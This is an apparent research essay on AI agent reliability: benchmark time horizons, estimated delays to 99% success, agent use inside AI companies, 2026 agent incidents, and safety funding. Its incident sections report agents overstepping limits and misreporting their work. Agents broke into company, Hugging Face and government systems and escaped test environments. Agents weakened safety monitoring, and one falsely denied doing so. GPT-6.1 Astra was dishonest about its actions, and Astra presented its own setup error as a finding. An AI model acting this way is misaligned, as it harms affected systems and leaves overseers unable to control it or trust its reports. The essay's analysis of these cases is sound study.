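A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it doesn't show whether an agent can repeat a particular success. Rabanser and colleagues tested this by measuring their four dimensions of reliability. They ran 14 models several times on each task in two benchmarks, τ-bench (the simulated customer-service work) and GAIA (questions that often require browsing the web or reading files). They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and changed the order or format of the data. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks normally but on 72% after rewording scores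 0.9 for robustness to wording. Over 18 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little.

The same Princeton University group's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* now covers 15 agents and 24 months. It includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, all noticeably more accurate than their predecessors. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The tracker lacks Claude Opus 4.8, the Claude Fable models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so it is at least one generation behind the best agents of late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's inconsistent results on ShellBench suggest that newer models are still unreliable.

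The comparison between accuracy and reliability depends partly on how each is scaled. Accuracy in the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while the overall reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. One agent that fails almost three quarters of its tasks scores 0.76 for reliability, because an agent that fails every time counts as consistent. Since weak agents already score this high, the index will rise slowly even if agents become much more useful, and nobody can convert a gain of 0.05 into months of delay.

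The separate measurements are more informative than the index. The most accurate agent in the tracker scored 0.54 on a test of whether it was more confident about the tasks it got right than about those it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. Calibration is a different measure, and it has improved. But an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence still doesn't help the user find the 20% it got wrong.

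Most agents cope well when a tool breaks, but some do much worse when a user merely rephrases the request. Larger models are often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. The Princeton group thinks that calibration and safety improved because developers worked on them directly, and that consistency could improve in the same way. If so, progress has been slow partly because developers have chosen to work on other things, and it could speed up once customers demand consistency.

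The group has corrected some of its measurements. Its first formula scored a task as completely inconsistent unless every run ended the same way, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. Some agents could find GAIA's answers in a stray file or on public websites, and every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because software was missing. The general pattern held after the corrections, but small differences between agents in this kind of test deserve little weight.

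### Agents at work in OpenAI and Epoch AI

Real jobs come with unclear instructions, missing files and colleagues who know things that nobody wrote down. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, reports how the company's agents do on research work that its staff delegate to them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents finished 46% without human help, up from 23% in March.

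Agents' performance varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A manager who knew only the 46% average would overestimate agents on inference code and underestimate them on training-run checks.

In September OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement is consistent with a 46% success rate on tasks of a few hours, because it concerned what agents can do, not how often they succeed.

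The rise from 23% to 46% also gives a rough idea of how fast agents are improving at real work. If these tasks typically take three hours, and the chance of success shrinks by a constant proportion with each extra hour, the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed half the time grew from about 1.4 hours to 2.7 hours in seven or eight months. That is slightly less than one doubling, and less than half as fast as METR's latest trend. This estimate could understate the progress, because researchers may have started giving agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

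In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. It graded the results against the criteria it would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average. But Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had handed it in.

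Fable's overcrowded chart was obviously unsuitable, but one of Astra's mistakes would have been easy to miss. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A reader who did not check how Astra had set up the experiment would have come away with a false conclusion.

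Epoch's score will probably understate progress, because the group removes tasks once models can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The score can therefore stay near 65% while AI does more and more of the office's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two newest leaders, and found that none met the employee standard.

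### Are the benchmark horizons tens of times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that results like OpenAI's discredit the most influential charts of AI progress. He compares the real-work figures with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the same models, the benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, are more than 110 times as long as either company's.

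Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimate for the best model available on 1 September 2026. The estimate is an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. But 26.7 hours may be too high. Starting from GPT-5's 25 minutes, a doubling every 3.6 months would have produced an 80% horizon of about five hours by that date. That is still 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so Naam's point still holds, but the comparison that uses the same models is fairer.

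Naam answers three objections to his argument, including that the Epoch index may be a poor way to estimate time horizons. Poor estimates could change the ratios a good deal, but they are unlikely to explain a factor of 33, because METR's own trend leads to a similar gap.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, but the evidence is hard to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers. Naam calls the removal irresponsible. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied in Epoch's results, which is evidence against a large lead among public models, but Anthropic may have better models that it hasn't released.

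The most interesting objection is that staff sometimes ask an agent for something nobody could do, perhaps because the data doesn't exist or the agent lacks access to it. Suppose that 17% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and that on the others the agent's chance of success halved with every 3.5 hours of task length. It would then succeed on about 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of three-hour tasks, which matches OpenAI's figures. With no impossible tasks, the same kind of curve through 46% at three hours would give an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. So impossible tasks could shorten the measured 80% horizon by a factor of about four.

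Another difference is that METR times people who are new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect researchers who know their own systems. If a newcomer needs four times as long, a 12-minute job at OpenAI would count as a 48-minute task at METR. Combined with the effect of the impossible tasks, this would shrink the gap from 33 times to about two. The fourfold figure is only a guess, but it shows that Naam's ratio could be correct even if the benchmark doesn't greatly exaggerate what agents can do.

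The ratio still matters because muddled requests and missing access are part of real work. A company deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised should therefore consider the 12-minute figure. The benchmarks are more relevant to someone worried that an agent with a clear goal and the right tools could, for example, break into a network.

### From half the time to 99%

The growth in time horizons offers a way to estimate how long an agent's unreliability might delay its use. Take a task that the best agents complete half the time. They will complete it at some higher rate once their horizon at that rate has grown to the length of the task. If horizons at every success rate double at the same pace, the wait is

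delay = doubling time × log₂(50% horizon / horizon at the required rate)

GPT-5's time horizon was 137 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The first is about 5.5 times the second, so the 80% horizon would have to double about 2.5 times to reach 137 minutes. As an illustration rather than a forecast, agents would go from 50% to 80% success on a 137-minute task in about nine months if horizons doubled every 3.6 months, or 17 months if they doubled every seven.

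Most people would want far better than 80% from a system that works without supervision. Since METR has no 99% horizon, the calculation needs an assumption about the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord supplied a simple one in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. Success then decays with length as a radioactive substance decays with time, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

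success rate = 2^(−t / 50% horizon)

To succeed 99% of the time, an agent needs tasks only 1.45% as long as its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, whose 50% horizon is 137 minutes, that is about two minutes. Raising the 99% horizon from two minutes to 137 takes about 6.1 doublings, or 22 months at the faster pace and 43 months at the slower one.

In Ord's model, each further nine of reliability divides the time horizon by ten, and making up that loss takes another 3.3 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is nearly two years per nine, about the rate Andrej Karpathy described for Tesla's driving software. Rabanser and colleagues want 99.9% to 99.999% reliability for high-stakes autonomous work. Agents would need 34 to 58 months to reach that range at the faster pace, and five and a half to more than nine years at the seven-month pace.

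### How fragile are these figures?

Ord's curve predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for GPT-5, but METR measured 25. The analyst Gus Hamilton later fitted a curve in which the risk of failure can rise or fall as a task goes on. Its shape parameter is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if the risk falls. Hamilton found shapes between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that his original assumption of constant risk was probably wrong.

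Falling risk sounds like good news, but it makes the wait for high reliability longer. If most of the failures come early, a short task is not much safer than a long one, and the 99% horizon is shorter than Ord's model implies. METR's own curve, extended to 99% for GPT-5, gives a long wait too:

| Assumed curve | Doublings from 50% to 99% | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
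| Constant risk | 6.1 | 22 | 43 |
| Falling risk, shape 0.9 | 6.8 | 24 | 48 |
| METR's curve for GPT-5 | 8.1 | 29 | 57 |
| Falling risk, shape 0.6 | 10.2 | 37 | 71 |

All these curves fit the data fairly well in the middle range but differ at the far end, where there are almost no data. Researchers also disagree about whether the risk of failure falls as a run goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that it rose, and that agents' performance could collapse within 16 steps of their own choosing.

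Part of the disagreement may come from pooling different tasks. If an agent fails immediately on half its tasks and never fails on the rest, the risk of failure across all of them starts high and drops to zero, even though it doesn't fall gradually within any task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that data like METR's can't distinguish this case from one where agents become less likely to fail as they work.

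METR has found this difference among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who could identify the tasks that GPT-5 always completed would have had no reason to wait 22 months before handing them over. Retrying the tasks it always failed would have been useless, so for those the employer had to wait for a better model.

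Finding out which tasks an agent does reliably takes a lot of testing. An agent with a true success rate of 90% has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row. To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, an employer would need about 300 attempts without a failure. A company that processes the same type of invoice thousands of times a month can easily run such a test, but a laboratory that wants an agent to design a new experiment each week can't. The laboratory also can't rely on the agent's own confidence instead if that confidence is little better than guessing.

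Nguyen and Fithian's results weaken even the simpler estimate for 80%. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls in the range where a task's length barely affects its difficulty. If agents do about equally well on five-minute and 25-minute tasks, a small change in the data could move the 80% horizon from one to the other. With a five-minute horizon, the delay would be 4.8 doublings (17 months at the faster pace) instead of 2.5. The absolute size of the horizons matters less, because the calculation uses only the ratio between them. If METR's human times were all too long by the same factor, the error would cancel. METR later raised GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes using a new task set, but pairing that with the old 80% horizon of 25 minutes would mix two different tests.

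The doubling time may also change during the wait. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has probably passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is capabilities improving twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the 22-month delay would shrink to about 17 months. But progress on real work has been slower. OpenAI's figures suggest a doubling every eight months, and at that rate 6.1 doublings would take about four years. By autumn 2026, more than a year after GPT-5's release, OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

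Another assumption is that reliability will keep improving as fast as the 50% horizon. METR's similar trends at 50% and 80% support this, but they measure average success on shorter tasks, not whether an agent that succeeds at a task once will succeed again. The Princeton results suggest that consistency could improve more slowly. But an agent that can do 100-hour tasks half the time may be able to use much of its ability to check its work on a two-hour task, and developers have strong commercial reasons to make it do so.

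Together, these points make a delay of two to six years plausible for unsupervised work that needs 99% success. The shorter end is more likely where the task is clear and a computer can check the result. The delay is much shorter where people can catch mistakes with little effort. For example, OpenAI's researchers already delegate tasks of a few hours to agents that fail at more than half of them.

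## Are unreliable systems held back in practice?

If the delay claim is right about how organisations behave, they would have kept AI agents away from valuable work in 2025 and 2026 until the agents made far fewer mistakes. AI companies did hold some models back in 2026, but they did so because the models were dangerously good at hacking or overstepped their instructions. Meanwhile, the companies handed more and more of their own research to agents.

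### The models that companies held back

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but that it wasn't always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model had improved on "laziness".

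So GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more reliable than its predecessor in the everyday sense of completing tasks. Jain judged it not reliable enough to release safely, but she was talking about its conduct. An agent that gives up easily can't overstep its instructions by much, so Astra's greater persistence may have made its conduct worse.

OpenAI had delayed the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, mainly because of its hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as able to find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company strengthened its safeguards before the September release and limited the most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. For a similar reason, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's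 *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. Both companies would have had less reason to hold these models back if the models had failed more often.

The holds were also short. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model in the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, weeks after the date it had planned for GPT-6.1.

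A hold on one model doesn't necessarily slow down the company that built it. In August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure computing environments, and the computing power assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59.2% within a week. OpenAI reports that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Their allocation rose by 17.2%, which implies that Astra-class experiments had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%.

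People may also keep using a model that most people outside the company can't get. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use. Thirteen of the 24 came from Anthropic's own account of Mythos Preview, so someone was apparently using that restricted model for real work. Anthropic's share is high partly because it publishes more than other companies. Jain said OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but she used the words "extremely high bar" only for models it ships to users. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before it is used internally.

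### Holding back because of ordinary mistakes

Ordinary unreliability has helped to stop some products. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT, partly because its age checks made too many errors, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). Nobody can review each conversation before a child sees it, so the error rate has to be very low. But OpenAI was also worried about users' mental health and wanted to focus on other products, so it might have postponed the feature even with a better age check.

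More often, people keep using a tool they don't trust. The investor Tomasz Tunguz cites a Stack Overflow survey in which 84% of software developers used AI tools but only 29% trusted them. Two thirds complained of code that was "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-written code took longer than writing it themselves. The survey doesn't measure how many businesses gave up on AI because of its mistakes. But far fewer developers would be using the tools if distrust usually made them stop.

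Distrust does keep people checking. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight cases, written up by OpenAI and academic partners, in which agents updated ageing scientific programs. Much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying results, because the agents couldn't judge whether the science was right. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that at Anthropic, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

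Use of unreliable systems spread quickly with people checking the work. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) covers Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. The number of users at customer organisations who weren't developers grew 189-fold between August 2025 and June 2026, though it started very low. By May 2026, about a quarter of individual users in a sample had asked Codex to do at least one job that an AI model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. OpenAI counted requests rather than successes, and Codex probably failed at many of these jobs, but users were evidently willing to let it try them.

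### Agents at the companies that build them

At the start of 2026, the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly. Until June, the research organisation's agents ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days per human workday, and by October for 5.7 per researcher. For more than two thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once.

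The median researcher's daily use was worth $2,400 at list prices in October, up from about $600 in August. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) puts the 90th percentile at $23,000. These values rise when researchers switch to more expensive models, even if they delegate the same work. Long runs don't guarantee good results, and researchers complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

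Even so, in a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is still remarkable because the agents, without human help, fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person several hours.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing, which Infobae covered, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. At OpenAI, the average engineer was using Codex for most of their AI work by December 2025, and the legal, finance and recruiting departments reached the same point around April 2026. Those departments, whose work is harder to test, were only about four months behind the engineers. Other employers will probably take longer, because OpenAI's staff have easy access to agents and to the people who build them.

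### Why use something that fails so often?

Suppose a research task would take a person three hours, but explaining it to an agent takes ten minutes and checking the result takes twenty. If the researcher discards every failed result, the agent saves time as long as it succeeds more than one time in six. At the 23% success rate that OpenAI measured in March, it would save an average of 11 minutes per task. At October's 46%, it would save 53 minutes.

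The success rate only doubled, but the time saved grew almost fivefold. This may help explain why use has grown so much faster than reliability. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measured the growth in use by the list price of what researchers used.

Automatic tests and retries make agents even more useful. If software can identify a correct result, three attempts at October's success rate would produce one up to 84% of the time, and the failed attempts would use only computing time.

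Agents can also work while the office is empty. Tunguz estimates that two eight-hour agent shifts outside the working day, at a 50% yield, would equal one person's day. He takes the 50% from OpenAI's finding that over half of tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, but that finding covered only successful tasks. In October agents finished 35% of tasks of that length unaided, so two shifts would equal about 70% of a person's day, which is still a good amount of work for hours when nobody would otherwise be working.

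AI development suits this way of working unusually well, because a laboratory can test much of the work automatically and most mistakes do it little harm. OpenAI's agents are especially good at troubleshooting its research systems. Several teams that used to hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them.

A company can publish faulty work if it can easily correct it later, whereas a hospital can't withdraw a wrong dose after a patient has taken it. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

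### Helping a researcher or replacing one

An assistant can be valuable even if someone regularly has to step in, but a replacement has nobody to do that, so its mistakes either stop the work or end up in the result. In the first half of 2026, people stepped in at least once on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully at OpenAI. If that was still true in October, when agents finished 35% of such tasks alone, they must have succeeded at more than 70% when people could step in. This figure is rough because OpenAI changed its method in between, but it suggests that the same agent can be a good assistant and a poor replacement.

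The same gap exists at Anthropic. Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributions in September, but Anthropic estimated that it led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind the estimate, which is a reason to doubt the exact number.

People still supply most of the direction. High-level planning was a minimal part of what OpenAI's agents produced. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that leading agents perform poorly when a research question has no fixed score to improve. In *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) uses the words "not yet" to summarise a new test of whether AI can automate AI research. This could change fairly soon. Staff whom OpenAI interviewed credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6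 Astra, but said Codex had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

Unreliable AI assistants may also speed up the development of more reliable ones. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. At that pace, what used to be four years of progress would take about two. But METR had no controlled experiment, and open-ended research may not have sped up as much.

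AI agents can go from helping researchers to replacing them without anyone deciding that they should, because an agent that is officially an assistant may still do much of its work unchecked. A researcher who spends two hours a day reviewing 5.7 workdays of agent activity has about 21 minutes to review each workday. As the number of agents grows, the researcher must either spend more of the day reviewing or let more of the work through unread.

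### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident came to light in July. While taking a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents kept pursuing a course nobody had authorised, which ordinary error doesn't explain, and a weak set-up let them. OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have prevented the break-in, which suggests it took less care with its own tests than with its products.

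OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training and paused training of its latest models for two weeks. It didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. It also isolated its systems better, monitored agents more closely and trained its models to respect limits. In a simulated version of the test without safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authority.

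By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). The full number may be much larger, since California's attorney general has sued the company over at least 80 escapes from test environments. Misplaced persistence and poor containment seem to have caused more of the known incidents than simple error. For example, agents posted messages to one another on public websites, against the instructions for their test. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* likens this more to spam than to hacking.

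OpenAI had known about one such case, on a German wiki, for weeks before outsiders revealed it. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that the company afterwards said it was "past time" to set standards for disclosing these incidents. In October, OpenAI described two agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of them falsely denied having done so. OpenAI thought over-persistence might be the reason but had no satisfying explanation.

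An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents reached Australian and US government websites in ways the company didn't intend. The most likely cause is again misplaced persistence, together with a set-up that gave the agent too much internet access. OpenAI has since restricted internet access during model development, which should make a repeat less likely. Australia is considering tougher rules.

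The way people set up the tests played a larger part in the four intrusions that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. Testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and the models broke into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also faults the models for pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment.

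Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic insisted in August that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions in its own tests, most of them by Claude Mythos 5. When the institute later replayed one scenario with newer Claude models, they attacked less often, which is mildly encouraging. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not extend to real work.

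Most of these diagnoses come from the companies whose agents misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of an agent's tools, and give them to investigators on request. Without such records, outsiders can't easily tell a reckless agent from one that followed badly written instructions.

If the agents had been more reliable at ordinary work, the break-ins would still have happened and might have been more frequent, because an agent that lost track of its task halfway through would have been less likely to get into a system.

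### Which uses have to wait?

Unreliability delays the use of AI where a mistake does serious harm before anyone can catch it, such as driving without a human or checking ages without review. It also delays replacing researchers altogether, because people still have to choose directions for agents and help them when they get stuck. It has done little to delay the use of AI for coding, office work or research assistance, where a person or a test can reject a bad result.

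AI developers mostly didn't wait for systems to become reliable before using them. For dangers that begin inside a laboratory, unreliability therefore adds little to the lead time (T), and the use of unreliable assistants may reduce it. The pauses of 2026 added only weeks or a few months. They depended on companies noticing bad conduct or a dangerous ability and choosing to act on it, which OpenAI and Anthropic did to different degrees.

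## Did money and attention for safety rise or fall while systems were unreliable?

If unreliability adds little lead time for some of the worst dangers, its value depends more on effort (E), the work people put into safety while they wait. Money is the easiest part of effort to count. The entire AI safety field spent about $9 million in 2017, and philanthropists alone will probably commit more than $1.3 billion to it in 2026. AI systems failed in public throughout those years, so their failures didn't stop funding from growing. They may still have slowed the growth, and philanthropic funding fell in 2023, just after ChatGPT had made AI famous.

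### Early estimates and grant records

The first estimates were rough. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do the most good, estimated that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, estimated about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from the effective altruism movement. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Given that range, spending could have fallen by three quarters since 2019 or risen by a quarter.

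Grant databases allow better totals for later years. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, counts research on severe risks from advanced AI and excludes work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. Open Philanthropy, probably the world's largest funder of this research, spent about $46 million on it in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, spent about $4 million. Together, the three spent roughly $80 million.

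The overview's total for 2024 is $111.2 million, but this includes $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and nearly $13 million from grant programmes that AI companies set up. Philanthropic funders gave the rest, about $88 million.

### What counts as safety?

Figures for how much Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, spent on AI safety in 2024 depend heavily on the definition. The overview credits it with $63.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* mentions roughly $25 million of spending by its technical AI safety team, which is only one of its teams working on AI. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts the 2024 total at $168 million, including technical research, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people for the field).

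All three could be correct. But the more than sevenfold increase from the overview's $46 million for 2023 to Coefficient's $351 million for 2025 overstates the growth in Coefficient's funding by an unknown amount, because the two figures use different definitions. By Coefficient's own definition, its commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August alone.

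Among the other philanthropic funders, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, directed more than $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $35 million, the Swiss nonprofit Macroscopic Ventures about $30 million and Schmidt Sciences about $10 million. With the smaller funds, total philanthropic funding for 2025 comes to about $500 million, though adding up these other funders takes some guesswork.

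In 2026, Longview's running total had risen by $177 million by June, and Macroscopic plans to give up to $100 million. The main funders will commit a little over $1.3 billion this year if Longview gives nothing more, or about $1.5 billion if it keeps up its pace. Some of this money is counted twice because the funders also give to one another.

| Year | Amount (US$) | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
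| 2017 | 9 million | All AI safety spending, roughly estimated |
| 2019 | 40 million | Effective altruist money only |
| 2020 | 10–50 million | All spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2022 | 117 million | Four philanthropic funds, narrow definition |
| 2023 | 80 million | Three philanthropic funds, narrow definition |
| 2024 | 88 million | Philanthropic funds, narrow definition |
| 2024 | 190–220 million | Philanthropic funds, using Coefficient's broader definition |
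| 2025 | 500 million | The same, with more funders |
| 2026 | 1.3–1.5 billion | The same, partly plans |

The later figures are also commitments, and some of the money will pay for work in later years. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, or about $23 million a year if Epoch spends it evenly. The increase in work during 2026 is therefore smaller than the increase in commitments.

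Tripling the money for safety work also doesn't triple the effort. Coefficient encourages its grantees to buy more computing power and to offer higher salaries so they can compete with AI companies for staff. If the cost of employing each researcher rose by half, tripling the budget would only double the number of researchers. Coefficient also says the field has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own shortage of staff is the main limit on its impact.

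### Government money

Governments began spending seriously in 2023. In April, less than five months after ChatGPT's release, the UK announced £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on the large general-purpose models behind such products. This was more than the main philanthropic funds gave that year, although the taskforce would spend it over a longer period. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November.

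In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its emphasis towards crime and national security. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund began with £15 million and grew to £27 million in early 2026, after OpenAI and other partners joined. The £27 million includes private money, so it is not all government spending.

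The US set up its own AI Safety Institute after the UK summit on AI safety in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept testing advanced models for security risks, so the new name alone doesn't show that the work shrank. The National Science Foundation's AI safety programme was worth $20 million over 2023 and 2024, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

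Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, thinks governments have found it harder to keep staff at their new institutes than to set the institutes up (interview in Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK institute, now leads Resolution, a new research organisation. Coefficient gave it $160 million, its largest AI safety grant and more than the UK's entire 2023 announcement. Some of the apparent new effort may therefore be experienced people moving from government to better-funded nonprofits.

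### What do the companies spend?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows how much they spend on safety, and most have never published a total. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* gives the best-known estimate, which is $32 million a year for four companies, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplies guesses about the size of the companies' safety teams by typical salaries, then doubles the result to cover other costs.

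The model dates from 2023 and assumes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had between five and 20 people working on safety. Its author suspected that the $32 million estimate was too low, because companies probably spend much more on computing power than nonprofits do. Treating the figure as a measurement would be unwise even for 2023, and it is useless for 2026. The same caution applies to any newer total that doesn't list the teams it covers and define safety. For example, training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests protects the public and also makes the product easier to sell, so a company could count the cost as either safety or product development.

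OpenAI made the most specific promise. In July 2023 it set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would be only 2% of the new total. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had taken second place to products. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share.

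OpenAI was racing to sell a very popular product, and the safety team needed the same computers as everyone else. It is hard to see complacency about unreliable AI in this story. A more reliable ChatGPT would have been even more popular, which might have made the competition for computing power worse.

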